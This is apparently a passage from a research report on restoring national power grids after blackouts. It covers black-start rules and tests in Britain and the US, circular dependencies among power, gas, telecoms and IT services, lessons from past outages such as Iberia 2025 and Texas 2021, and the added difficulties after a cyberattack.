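Britain is further along with small generators on local networks. The Distributed ReStart project showed that these generators could start a restoration, and NESO has since contracted some of them. Supplying 500 MW from them in each of Britain's seven restoration regions would cut the time needed to restore 60 percent of demand by about 12 percent, and supplying 1,000 MW would cut it by about 21 percent. But a single local plan may have only tens of megawatts under contract, and only a few network companies will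 have such a plan by the end of 2026. Most small generators also lack dependable communications and are not required to withstand a long shutdown.

By the time of the draft, NESO had completed 13 capability tests of its restoration contractors and scheduled four more. In the most extensive, the contractor energised busbars at three voltages, two circuits and two transformers. In another, the contractor energised one of the large transformers that link Britain's 275 kV and 132 kV networks. The tests used real equipment, but each covered only a small part of what a national restart would require.

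### How well the starting units have been tested

Nobody can rehearse a complete black start, because that would mean shutting down the grid first. Evidence that the plans would work comes from simulations, drills and tests of individual pieces.

In the United States, the most detailed public account is the 2018 review by FERC staff and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. They examined nine utilities and grid operators, all anonymous volunteers. The reviewers sought organisations they considered competent, including some that already did more testing than the rules required, so the results probably show the better end of the industry.

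All nine had concluded that they had enough black-start units for their plans. Several had fewer to choose from than a decade earlier, because old stations had closed or become uneconomic under environmental rules. Most planned on at least two units for each island, but one relied on a single unit per island. Some owners thought the payments for black-start service were too low, and some participants noted that the stations next in line to start generally got nothing extra for their part in the plan.

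At least once every three years, the unit must pass a test in which it only has to start with no outside supply and energise a busbar. Some participants also energised the cranking path, and some of them went as far as starting the next power station. All of them learned something useful, such as the need for the 4 kV method. The test that revealed that need has always stopped short of the next station because that station's owner feared damage without compensation. The organisations involved are also allowed only two hours a year for that test.

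A short test can miss problems that appear in a real restart, as happened in South Australia after the statewide blackout of September 2016. The black-start unit started as planned, but it could not energise the next power station because a breaker between them tripped and would not stay closed. In earlier tests, which the equipment had passed, staff closed the breakers before starting the unit, so the voltage rose gently in both stations together. During the blackout, they connected the next station after the unit had reached full voltage, and the transformers drew a large surge of current.

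The reviewers nevertheless decided against making the longer tests compulsory. Many utilities would have to cut off customers to run them, and the added burden might lead owners to withdraw their units from black-start service. The reviewers recommended voluntary tests where feasible. That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves some utilities relying on computer models to check the type of connection that failed in South Australia.

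The models varied in quality. Some participants based them on measurements from normal start-ups of the next station, while others used rules of thumb for how much its motors would draw. A few simulated electrical faults on the cranking path, while others assumed that a fault would trip the black-start unit and force them to start over.

### The rules in force

In the United States, NERC writes reliability standards, which FERC can enforce once it has approved them. The approved standards listed in a 2025 FERC filing include two on restoration, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3. EOP-005-3 applies mainly to transmission operators and the owners of black-start units. Each transmission operator must have a plan that identifies its black-start units and cranking paths, sets voltage and frequency limits, and explains how nuclear stations will get outside power. The operator must review the plan every year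 and, at least every five years, verify that it works through simulation, testing or analysis of real events. It must keep paper or electronic copies in both its main and backup control rooms.

*Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* covers reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas and direct how neighbouring systems reconnect. Their plans take effect when, for example, operators use black-start units to re-energise a dead area.

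EOP-005-3 requires field staff with unusual restoration tasks to have at least two hours of training every two years, which seems little for work that most of them will never have done in a real blackout. The standard also sets no time limit for restoring power, so a utility can comply with a sound, well-tested plan that takes a week.

The European Union has had a network code on electricity emergency and restoration since 2017. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration*, the code is binding. It defines a blackout state, in which part or all of the transmission system has stopped operating, and a restoration state, in which all activity aims to re-establish the system and keep it secure. Local network companies must reconnect the amount of demand that the transmission operator specifies, after allowing for the generation on their own networks.

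Under a policy the UK government issued in 2021, Britain's system operator, NESO, must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a blackout and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* confirms that this capability must be in place by 31 December 2026. NESO can comply even if the capability is never tested in a real blackout.

According to the draft framework, owners of 83 percent of the generating capacity under NESO's agreements (60,000 of 72,000 MW) had confirmed that by the deadline their plants would be able to go 72 hours without outside power. Owners of 78 percent of the capacity expected to complete all the required checks, which include cyber security and telephone tests. NESO considers this enough to meet the targets.

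Some of the supporting rules will be late. Under the draft framework, new requirements on regional restoration plans and switching speed were expected to take effect in the second half of 2026. NESO's *Proposed Grid Code Changes* (2026), a September consultation, now schedules them to reach the energy regulator, Ofgem, for a decision in late spring 2027. NESO does not regard the delay as critical, and all the local network companies had already said they were confident of managing ten-minute blocks.

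The same proposals would give the owner of the high-voltage network in England and Wales more freedom to switch lines back on without asking NESO each time, as the two Scottish owners already can. That should save time and would reduce the number of calls that have to get through. One member of the working group objected that regional differences would remain, so a company running power stations in several regions from one control room would have to follow different procedures for each region during a national emergency.

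Assessments of whether Britain can meet the 24-hour target depend heavily on NESO's model. An industry working group that no longer meets drew up many of the model's assumptions, and NESO has since added to them from experience and engineering judgement. NESO rates the risk that these assumptions no longer match reality at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score in its list of risks to the programme.

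## What must already be working before the grid and other services can restart?

A black start, which restarts the grid without electricity from outside it, still depends on other services. The first power stations need fuel, control rooms have to communicate with substations and power stations, and staff have to be able to log in to their computers. Gas pipelines, telephone networks and data centres provide much of this, but they also need electricity.

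### Loops and how to break them

Planners can draw these needs as a graph, with a point for each service and an arrow from it to everything it needs in order to start. If the arrows lead from a service back to itself, the services along the way form a loop, called a bootstrap dependency.

A loop of services that depend on each other can restart if at least one of them has its own stores, such as batteries or a tank of diesel. Those stores must last until the other services can supply it again.

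A country's infrastructure contains many overlapping loops of services that depend on each other, and each loop needs at least one service that can last long enough by itself. To check for this, a planner can draw the dependencies as arrows, cross out every service that would last long enough, and see whether the remaining arrows still form a loop. If they do, the services in that loop will stay down until help arrives from outside. The test is too strict for a service with alternatives, such as a second pipeline or a satellite phone, because that service needs only one of them to work.

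Suppose restoring power to a region takes 16 hours, and grid operators rely throughout on a communications hub that gets grid power back only at the end.

| Endurance of the hub | Time to restore power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 hours | The hub fails halfway through and the restoration stalls |
| 24 hours | 16 hours | Power returns with 8 hours to spare |
| 24 hours | 32 hours, because staff work manually | The hub fails with 8 hours of work left |

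In the last row, operators have lost the software that normally controls the grid, and working by hand takes twice as long. The same hub was adequate before, and nobody has attacked it. An attack that only slows a restoration can therefore stop it, and a battery sized for an undamaged grid may be too small after a cyberattack.

The hub's backup power also starts running down when the blackout begins, so the time operators spend working out what happened leaves them less time to restore its supply. But the hub needs power only at its own site, so operators could keep even the 8-hour hub running by supplying its district within the first few hours, if the island can carry that load so early.

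Real restorations depend on many hubs. If each of ten hubs has a 95 percent chance of lasting long enough, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten last is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).

### Electricity and telecommunications

The loop in this example exists in practice. *Interdependency effects on the electricity grid following a "Black Sky" hazard* (Monken, 2017) describes it from inside PJM, the American grid operator. The paper is about widespread blackouts lasting weeks or months. Its main example is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, but most of the dependencies it describes would be the same after a cyberattack.

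Operators control most substations remotely, partly over commercial networks. Their control centres can run on backup generators for three to five days, but the communications networks they rely on are less well prepared for long outages. If those networks' switching stations lose power, a control centre cannot operate distant substations even while its own generators are running. Crews would then have to read instruments and work circuit breakers at each site. Monken expects that there would be too few people to do this, and that information would arrive too late to prevent further outages.

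Monken listed as open questions how many sites must stay connected during a black start and how much voice and data traffic they need. If a few telephone calls per substation are enough, a utility might manage with its own radios, but full remote control needs much more traffic. Some utilities may have answered these questions since 2017.

Grid operators can make the problem worse by following their own plans. These plans restore power to power stations and gas facilities first, so Monken thinks other essential services are unlikely to get power before their backup supplies run out. The paper compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because a choice that protects the grid may disable a service the grid depends on.

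### Electricity and gas

Gas-fired power stations usually keep little or no gas on site. According to Monken, those supplied by pipeline shut down within hours if deliveries stop. The gas industry in turn needs electricity for wells and processing plants. Most pipeline compressors burn some of the gas they move, but companies are converting a growing share to electric motors.

Texas nearly faced this loop in February 2021. According to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, extreme cold cut gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana to less than half of January's average. Equipment froze, some wells lost power, and companies shut others to protect them. Power stations also froze, and many that could otherwise have run could not get enough gas.

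In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency of the Texas grid fell below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective equipment would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid might have gone down. The grid operator, ERCOT, cut off enough customers to bring the frequency back up after about four and a half minutes. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the crisis, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

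ERCOT had 28 black-start units, and all used gas as their main fuel. Around the most dangerous moment, four were out of action and two could run only at reduced output, which removed 14 percent of total black-start capacity. That figure probably understates the shortage, because a restart could have taken days and more units were failing during that time. Over the whole event, 82 percent of the units failed, ran at reduced output or would not start at some point, but this exaggerates the shortage because the problems did not all happen at once.

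Texas also could not count on restarting with imported power, because its links to neighbouring grids have a capacity of only about 1,220 MW. ERCOT's chief executive told Congress that a full blackout could have left 90 percent of Texans without power "for weeks", according to *"Black Start" Capability is Critical to a Resilient Electric Grid* by Naumann, a former executive at the energy company Exelon. Naumann notes that the weakness was already evident during a cold spell in 2011, when nearly half of ERCOT's black-start units were either on a scheduled outage or failed.

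The crisis led to a closer study of how Texas would restart its grid. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) examined nine electricity and gas organisations. ERCOT had confirmed through simulations that it had enough black-start units, but the simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. Most gas production and processing plants in the state run on grid electricity, and some gas companies said that only a limited number of their facilities had backup power.

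Units that can burn either gas or fuel oil can restart on oil without waiting for gas. Some owners kept enough oil on site to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours, and ERCOT planned to require at least 72 hours in its next contracts, with exemptions if too few units qualified. That would cover a restart lasting a day or two. However, one owner reported that replenishing its oil by truck took 7 to 20 days. If gas had not returned when a 72-hour supply ran out, a unit with that resupply time could be without fuel for 4 to 17 days, though partial deliveries or running at lower output would shorten the gap.

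Power plants with fuel stored on site may still be unable to start in a blackout. One owner reported that some units had to run on gas before they could switch to oil, and some needed outside electricity to start on oil. The oil stored at such units would not help restart the grid after a complete blackout. Nuclear plants have a similar limitation. Monken notes that they typically hold up to 18 months' worth of fuel but may not operate without outside grid power.

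A power station with a gas contract may still be unable to get gas in a blackout, because the scheduling platforms that companies normally use to book deliveries may be offline. Several power station owners therefore use a more expensive service that lets them take gas without booking. FERC and NERC also found that the state's rationing rules put homes ahead of all power stations, including black-start units. Following these rules could leave homes with gas but delay the return of their electricity.

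Better planning between the electricity and gas industries would help, and it may be cheaper than new equipment. Many participants did not know whom to call in an emergency. After the 2021 storm, one transmission company's list of priority customers grew from about 200 to more than 2,000, and another company did not know which customers the authorities considered most important at each stage of a restart. FERC and NERC recommended a joint restoration plan that covers which gas facilities to supply with power and when.

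They also recommended using gas already in storage. Backup generators at storage sites and along pipelines could move this gas to power stations without waiting for wells and processing plants to restart. They thought keeping production going during a blackout would take an "exorbitant amount" of planning. Stored gas has the same role as the hub's battery, but only if the pipeline from the storage site to the power station works.

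Two years later, NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended these recommendations to the rest of the mainland United States. More than 150 black-start units, totaling about 19,000 MW, had outages during a December 2022 storm, and 119 of them ran on gas. NERC wants restoration plans to distinguish customers that are critical to the public from those that are critical to the restart, such as gas processing plants.

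All of this evidence comes from severe cold, which froze equipment and raised demand for gas at the same time. A cyberattack in mild weather would do neither, so more gas would be available for power stations. But an attack that disabled pipeline controls could interrupt deliveries in any season, and the simulations that assumed uninterrupted gas would then be just as wrong.

### Water, fuel deliveries and payments

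Water utilities need electricity for pumping and treatment, and many power stations need water for cooling or steam. This mutual dependence is often weaker than the one between electricity and gas, because power stations can draw cooling water directly from a river or lake, and water towers can keep taps running for a while after the pumps stop.

The Texas crisis showed how quickly a failure in one service can spread to others in the loop. When Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to water pumping stations and nursing homes. Officials told more than 14 million people in Austin, Houston, San Antonio and other cities to boil their water after burst pipes and power cuts. A water shortage at a power station would then have completed the loop.

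Backup generators need diesel, which somebody has to order, pump into a truck and drive to the site. The depot's pumps need electricity, the truck needs fuel and a passable road, and the supplier usually expects to be paid through a bank. Each step may depend on a service that cannot run until the generator has fuel, such as the telephone exchange that carries orders to the supplier.

People can remove some of these dependencies by agreement. For example, a supplier can deliver on credit and keep records on paper, so deliveries can continue if the payment system fails. But a depot without grid power still needs a generator or a way to load trucks without powered pumps. NERC advises owners of black-start units that can use two fuels to check how they would contact their suppliers during a blackout, including the companies that deliver by truck or barge.

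### Computers that need other computers

A control system can have electricity and undamaged software and still fail to start because it depends on another computer that isn't working. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and international partners published a guide listing services that operational technology (OT) often shares with office systems. The table shows the main ones and the typical consequences of losing them.

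| Shared service | What it does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks who may log in | Operators are locked out of working equipment |
| Name and address lookup | Helps computers find one another | Servers start but cannot connect |
| Certificates | Prove that a computer or program is genuine | Computers refuse each other's connections |
| Time | Keeps clocks in step | Valid certificates look expired, and fault records don't line up |
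| Storage | Holds programs and data for several systems | Several systems fail to start together |
| Backup | Holds copies for reinstalling systems | Staff cannot rebuild what they have lost |

These services can depend on each other within a single company. Suppose staff can reach the backup server only by logging in through the identity service, and the only spare copy of the identity service is on the backup server. Nobody notices the problem while both are running. After a complete shutdown, staff can't log in to the backup server to restore the identity service, even if the company has plenty of diesel for its generators.

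Operators can break this kind of loop with stored information, such as an emergency password on paper or a clean copy on a disk in a safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells operators to remove such dependencies by building separate services inside the OT network. It also recommends testing with all vital systems disconnected at once, because disconnecting them one at a time may hide some dependencies.

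Large technology companies have been caught in such loops too. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, now Meta, lost its services worldwide for about six hours. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) traces the outage to commands that staff issued during routine maintenance. These changed the settings of the routers that carry traffic between the company's data centres. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the same fault had affected many of its engineers' internal tools, which made the problem harder to diagnose and fix.

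Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cited news reports that employees could not log on to internal tools and that engineers could not get into data centres to make repairs. If the entry systems depended on the failed network, as seems likely, engineers needed the network to reach the equipment they had to repair to restore it.

An outage at Rogers, a large Canadian telecommunications company, began on 8 July 2022 and lasted about 26 hours while the company gradually restored service. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet or other services, and the failure also disrupted electronic payments and emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, examined the causes.

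During an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers, which carried all the company's traffic. The routers crashed within minutes. Engineers would normally have repaired them remotely over a management network, but that network ran through the same core, so it failed too. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment.

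Those people also used Rogers phones and internet service, so the company had to send SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites to let staff talk to each other. At first, staff could not see the routers' error logs, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they could not easily tell which one to reverse. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, more than half of the outage. In the earlier example, the 8-hour hub would have failed before anyone knew what to repair.

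Neither company was under attack, and Rogers could borrow its competitors' networks. After a simultaneous attack, those networks might be down too. Repairs would then stall rather than just take longer, because staff would need a working network to restore their own and would have no obvious way to get one.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, added backup links through other companies and given its emergency staff phones that don't depend on its own service. Xona Partners considered these measures satisfactory and recommended others. Rogers told the CRTC that it had implemented all the recommendations in a July 2026 letter, which is listed in the regulator's *General Information* file on the outage. The repairs were fairly ordinary, which suggests that noticing a digital loop can be harder than removing it.

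### Cloud and AI services

The newest circular dependencies involve data centres that infrastructure operators neither own nor control. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, December 2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI services in turn need data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

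A handful of companies provide much of the cloud computing that other organisations use, so water, power and telephone companies that appear independent may lose the same cloud service at once. A data centre in another region may still have power, but the operator needs a working connection to reach it, and that connection may also have failed.

The effect of losing a cloud or AI service depends on what the operator uses it for. A control room that uses AI only to improve forecasts of electricity demand can fall back on older methods, but staff who log in through a cloud service, or keep their only clean copies of software there, cannot restart without it. An operator that isolates its vital systems after an attack also cuts them off from outside cloud and AI services, even when the provider is working normally.

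Losing a service that only speeds up restoration can still be serious, because the batteries that restoration relies on may run out before the slower work is finished. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. An operator may still have a written manual procedure but too few people who can carry it out quickly.

Recovery planners may also have trouble finding these dependencies. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the United States does not formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure. As a result, the sector lacks the asset mapping and information-sharing arrangements that its importance would justify. A grid operator might therefore reconnect a data centre late in the restoration, unaware that a water utility or telephone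 company cannot restart without it.

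## How long did recovery take after past large outages, and why?

When a whole grid collapsed but its equipment survived, most users usually had power again within about a day. Spain took about 18 hours in 2025 and Portugal about 12. Puerto Rico took eleven months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, because the storm had destroyed much of the network.

How long recovery takes depends heavily on how much equipment is broken and whether a neighbouring grid can send power. It also depends on whether the black-start units work and whether staff can still contact one another.

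### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, a mild Monday. Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that about 55 million people lost power and calls it the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, found no single cause in its final report, published in March 2026 (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

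Conditions for a restart were good because the collapse had left the lines and power stations largely undamaged and the rest of the European grid was running normally. The French operator re-energised a line into the Basque Country at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. Power arrived from Morocco at 13:04, and a line from France into Catalonia was live at 13:35. By then several Spanish hydroelectric stations had begun to start without power from the grid, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology.

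The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) contains the most detailed timeline. Spain's restoration plans divided the mainland into seven zones, each with hydro stations that could start without outside power. On the day of the outage, three main islands (separately powered parts of the grid) formed, one in Catalonia and one in the Basque Country, both with French support, and one in the south with Moroccan support. Hydro stations started smaller islands in the Duero valley, Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria.

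| Time | Hours since the collapse | Progress in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 0.2 | First line from France live |
| 13:07 | 0.6 | First customers connected (31 MW) |
| 15:14 | 2.7 | First thermal generating unit connected |
| 19:53 | 7.3 | Catalan and Basque islands joined |
| 21:20 | 8.8 | 13 thermal units connected |
| 23:32 | 11 | 21 thermal units connected, about half of demand supplied |
| 04:00 | 15.5 | All transmission substations live |
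| 07:00 | 18.5 | 99.95 percent of demand supplied |

The first 31 MW was about 0.1% of national demand. The government's report gives both 22:30 and 23:32 as the time supply reached half of demand, so restoring the first half took 10 or 11 hours and the second half about 8. Restoration normally speeds up somewhat during a black start as the islands grow.

Nuclear stations had priority, and by 14:46, a little over two hours after the collapse, all of them had confirmed a secure outside supply for their own equipment. The usual target in the American planning software described earlier is four hours. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four reactors running before the blackout took no part in the restart. Gas-fired stations carried much of the load instead, reaching about 12,000 MW.

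Published figures for the length of Spain's blackout range from 16 to 26 hours, mainly because they measure different things. All the substations on the transmission grid had power again after about 15.5 hours, but some of the streets they serve may still have lacked it. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that 99.95 percent of demand was back at 07:00 the next day. EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a set of slides from an American research institute, gives 23 hours for all demand. The operator ended the official state of emergency at 14:36 that day, after 26 hours.

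Early announcements can also make recovery seem further along than it is. At about 17:00, Red Eléctrica said power had returned to parts of ten Spanish regions, but supply did not reach half of demand until more than five hours later.

### How much the neighbours helped

Several of Spain's own black starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report, lists unsuccessful attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, which operators had to re-energise from neighbouring zones. Outside help was also interrupted when the connection to Morocco tripped at 14:34, an hour and a half after it had come back, and operators had to restart the southern electrical island.

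The Spanish government's report calls the links to France and Morocco essential to restoring power quickly. But Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of Spain's links would not have sped up the recovery, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

Both views can be right. According to Linnert and colleagues, France supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW, together only about 12 percent of Spain's demand of roughly 25,000 MW. The imports helped most at the beginning, when they started gas-fired stations and gave the islands a steady frequency. After that, the pace of recovery depended more on how quickly Spain's own stations started and operators could reconnect customers. A second line of the same size would have added little, but without any line, recovery might have taken many hours longer, especially in the areas where black starts had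 failed.

Portugal's experience gives a better idea of how a grid restarts without a neighbour's help. The country had two stations capable of a black start, one gas-fired and one hydroelectric, and the first attempts failed. The stations succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time, nearly four and nearly five hours after the collapse. Operators then built an island around each station and, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, gradually reconnected small loads.

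The two stations could supply about 1,130 MW at full output, according to the capacities in EPRI's slides. Portugal had been using about 7,700 MW, so the two could have met about 15 percent of demand, and operators had to use them to start other stations to restore more. With only one of the 330 MW gas units running, a block of customers drawing 5 percent of capacity would use about 16 MW.

At 18:36, a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the European grid. It carried power from France through Spain, which was still mostly blacked out. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, less than six hours later. It is unknown how long Portugal would have needed alone, but in the six hours before the reconnection it had restored power only to two small, isolated sections of its grid.

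Small faults caused delays even in the later stages of recovery. At 21:39 operators tried to close another line between the two countries, but a faulty breaker kept it out of service for five hours. Other lines were already carrying power, so the delay probably mattered little, but the same fault on the only available line would have been serious.

The day after the blackout, Prime Minister Luís Montenegro said that two black-start stations were not enough and that the government wanted two more, according to ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function*. The head of APREN, Portugal's renewable energy association, later cautioned that more such stations would make restoration more complex. A failure during a poorly coordinated restart could bring the system down again, as Portugal Resident's *Blackout “working group” hears how initial ideas may not actually be the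 answer* reports.

The case for adding stations looks stronger, since both existing ones failed at first. If each station had a 30 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, two stations would both fail 9 percent of the time, and four would all fail less than 1 percent of the time. Operators could limit the complexity by keeping some stations in reserve instead of building four islands at once. But the failures are unlikely to be independent if the stations share a design, a fuel supplier or an untested procedure.

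### Communications, transport and deaths

The transmission operators' voice systems kept working throughout the Iberian blackout, but some distribution companies and power stations lost theirs. The expert panel lists this among the reasons that restoration was slow. Distribution companies connect the blocks of customers that each island needs, so a transmission operator who can't reach them may have a generator ready but no load to connect to it.

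Public networks lost service over several hours. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, saw Portugal's internet traffic fall by about half immediately and by about 90 percent within five hours. Spain's traffic was down about 60 percent at first and 80 percent later. Some of the first drop came from home routers losing power. The later decline is consistent with batteries at mobile masts running down, and it came while most of the peninsula was still without power.

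The blackout also stopped trains and traffic lights. Rescuers in Spain helped about 35,000 rail passengers, according to the government. Wikipedia's article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists at least seven deaths in Spain. The reported causes include fumes from a generator and the failure of a home medical device.

Such counts include only the deaths that somebody has connected to the outage, so the true number may be higher. For the 2003 blackout in North America, a later statistical study estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone, many times the number first reported. In Puerto Rico, the official toll from Hurricane Maria stood at 64 for months. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months. That figure covers all the storm's effects, not only the long loss of electricity.

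### What the expert panel recommended

ENTSO-E's panel wants realistic tests of black-start units at least every three years, including tests of whether a unit can run an isolated section of the grid. The tests should cover different operating modes and particular kinds of load, such as hydro pumps and batteries. Digital Substation, a trade publication, says a test should also follow any significant change to a station's voltage regulation or protection equipment.

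This is more demanding than the American rule and more likely to reveal a problem like the breaker trip in South Australia in 2016. European owners may well raise the same objections that led American reviewers to reject compulsory longer tests.

The panel recommends that grid operators and key power stations have voice and telemetry (automatic readings from distant equipment) that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout without using public networks. Spain needed about 18.5 hours to restore nearly all demand, so a 24-hour system would have lasted long enough. If restoration had taken twice as long, the system would have run out 13 hours too early.

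A Portuguese parliamentary working group has proposed 72 hours of independent power for key services, an independent alert system and an overhaul of SIRESP, the emergency services' radio network (dos Santos Cardoso and Palma, Euronews, 2026). Britain's restoration plans also use a 72-hour period for power stations.

The panel also wants clear rules for reconnecting small solar installations. On a sunny afternoon, a district that operators expect to use power may send power back instead, which can destabilise a small island. After a blackout at night, this problem would not arise until morning. Operators in Spain could not see or control much of the output from small solar installations, and the panel found that uncontrolled renewable output had made islands hard to keep stable.

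Finally, the panel recommends joint training at least every three years for transmission operators, distribution companies and major grid users. The training would cover who controls the frequency in an island, how to connect customers and how to join islands. All these recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no remit to monitor them. National regulators will have to decide whether a power station that skips its test faces any consequence.

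### Four other outages

The table compares the Iberian blackout with four earlier outages. The times are approximate, and they depend on how each investigation counted users.

| Outage | Physical damage | Working neighbour | Black start | Communications | Return of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America, 2003 | Little | Yes | Played a smaller part | Grid operators' systems mostly held; many mobile masts failed | Most users within two days; up to four days in parts of the US |
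| Italy, 2003 | Little | Yes | Several problems | Some links failed as batteries ran down | Mainland about 14 hours; Sicily about 18 |
| South Australia, 2016 | Several transmission lines | Yes | Both contracted services failed | Mostly held; some remote areas lost phones | 80 to 90 percent of the load that could be restored within 8 hours; the last users after 13 days |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Much of the network | No | Not the main constraint | About 95 percent of mobile masts failed | About half of customers after three months; nearly all after eleven |
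| Spain, 2025 | Little or none | Yes | Some successes, several failures | Grid operator's system held; some others failed | Half of demand after 10 to 11 hours; nearly all after 18.5 |
| Portugal, 2025 | Little or none | Yes, after 6 hours | Succeeded after failed attempts | Public networks faded within hours | About 12 hours |

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It began in Ohio, where a software fault had silenced the alarms in a utility's control room, so the operators did not know that their lines were failing. Most of the surrounding grid kept running, as did a section in western New York that had separated from the rest of the grid. Operators used that section, which had large hydro stations, to restore power in New York and Ontario. New York City had all its power back after about 29 hours.

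Ontario's shortages lasted longer. Officials asked people to save electricity for more than a week, partly because some of the province's nuclear reactors needed days to return to service. The power lines were live by then, but there was not enough generation to meet normal demand. A country that depends heavily on nuclear power could have the same problem after any sudden grid collapse.

Italy's blackout came six weeks later, at about 03:30 on a Sunday. Italy had been importing around a quarter of its electricity, and it lost those imports after lines in Switzerland failed. Power returned first in the north, near the working grids of France and Switzerland, then spread down the peninsula and reached Sicily last. Large thermal stations were supposed to keep running through the collapse, but most shut down, so operators had to restart them with power from elsewhere.

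South Australia's blackout on 28 September 2016 cut power to about 850,000 customers after a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission towers. The state had contracts with two black-start services, but neither restarted the grid. One could not energise the next power station because of the breaker problem described earlier. The other failed because a small diesel generator needed for the start broke down.

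Operators then started the state's largest power station using electricity from the line to neighbouring Victoria, and the first customers had power less than three hours after the collapse. The tests and contracts therefore contributed very little to the restart, which relied mostly on a connection built mainly for trading power. Customers whose supply ran through the broken towers waited longest, because restoring their power required repairs as well as a restart.

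Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left all of the utility's roughly 1.5 million customers without electricity. The storm damaged the network, and the island had no neighbouring grid to supply power. Crews had to replace poles, towers and wire across mountainous terrain, and most workers and materials had to arrive by sea or air. Two other hurricanes had just hit Texas and Florida and used up some of the same supplies. The utility was also bankrupt and had neglected maintenance for years.

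The restored service was also fragile. On 9 November, a major transmission line failed soon after its repair, and generation fell from about 40 percent of normal to 18 percent. The line was back within about a day, but early percentages are not a reliable sign of steady progress, because a single fault can undo weeks of gains in a network with few spare routes.

### How far these cases apply to a simultaneous attack

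In these outages, recovery took far longer where equipment was destroyed. In South Australia's blackout, most customers had power back the same evening, but some behind the damaged lines waited for days. A simultaneous attack that left the physical network intact would be much less likely to cause months without power on Puerto Rico's scale. Restarts that took hours would be a poor guide to recovery if the attack destroyed large equipment that takes months to replace.

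The cases also suggest that planners should expect some black starts to fail. Some failed in Spain, Portugal and South Australia even though all three had plans, and South Australia also had contracts and tests. In every blackout with a fast recovery, a working neighboring grid compensated for these failures, so we can't tell from these cases how long a national grid would take to recover by itself. A complete collapse in Texas in 2021 might have provided an answer, because the Texas grid has only small links to other grids, but operators prevented one.

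No opponent interfered with any of these restorations. In Spain, staff could re-energize a line without worrying that an intruder would reopen the breaker or falsify the readings. They started work before anyone had established the cause. A Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage the next day, when nearly all demand already had power, and the government committee later spent more than 1,200 hours examining digital systems. Cortinas said the panel's findings gave no indication of a cyberattack. If operators had waited even six hours to check their control systems, and everything else had taken the same time, a 24-hour backup power supply for communications would have run out before the restoration was complete.

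Telephone networks, railways and payment systems in Spain and Portugal were also in fairly good condition. They had mainly just lost electricity, and the same was largely true in 2003. After a simultaneous attack, some of these systems would be damaged as well as without power.

If an attack blacked out a whole country and also disabled its communications, recovery would probably take at least 12 to 18 hours. A small country with strong grid connections and good luck might recover faster, and a blackout of only part of a grid could also be quicker to reverse. There isn't enough evidence to estimate an upper limit, because the record contains few national blackouts and none under these conditions.

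## What changes when the cause was a cyberattack?

After a cyberattack, an undamaged substation may still be unsafe to use, because its software or settings could have been altered, its readings could be false, and the attacker could still have access. Operators can often restore service within hours by working the equipment by hand, but rebuilding the control systems from offline copies known to be clean can take weeks or months.

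### Working equipment that nobody can trust

Altered settings can go unnoticed until conditions change. A protective relay, for example, opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. With the wrong settings, it might behave normally while an island is small and then disconnect a healthy line as operators add customers. False readings are dangerous because operators act on them. If the screen shows low voltage during a black start, they will raise it. If the true voltage was already high, they may trip the generator or damage equipment.

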